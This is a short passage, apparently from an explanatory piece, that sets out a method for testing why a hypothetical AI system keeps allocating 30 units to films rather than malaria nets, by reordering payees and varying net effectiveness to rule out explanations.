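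5. Keep the original instruction and the facts, and change the order of the payees. If the 30 units go to whichever payee comes second, the operator can rule out films as the reason. Then vary how many people a unit of nets protects. If spending on films falls as nets become more effective, the system is weighing one against the other. If it stays at exactly 30 units even when nets become a hundred times as effective, the operator can rule out the kind of weighing that responds to how much good the nets do.

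Suppose the system passes the first test by buying only nets when told to prevent malaria. Suppose also that, when left to choose, it still spends 30 units on films, even after it learns the facts and is told it doesn't have to, and regardless of the order in which the payees are listed. Inability, ignorance and a mistaken belief that it must fund films would then be poor explanations. The system might value films, or training might have given it a habit of funding them that it drops whenever someone gives it a definite goal.
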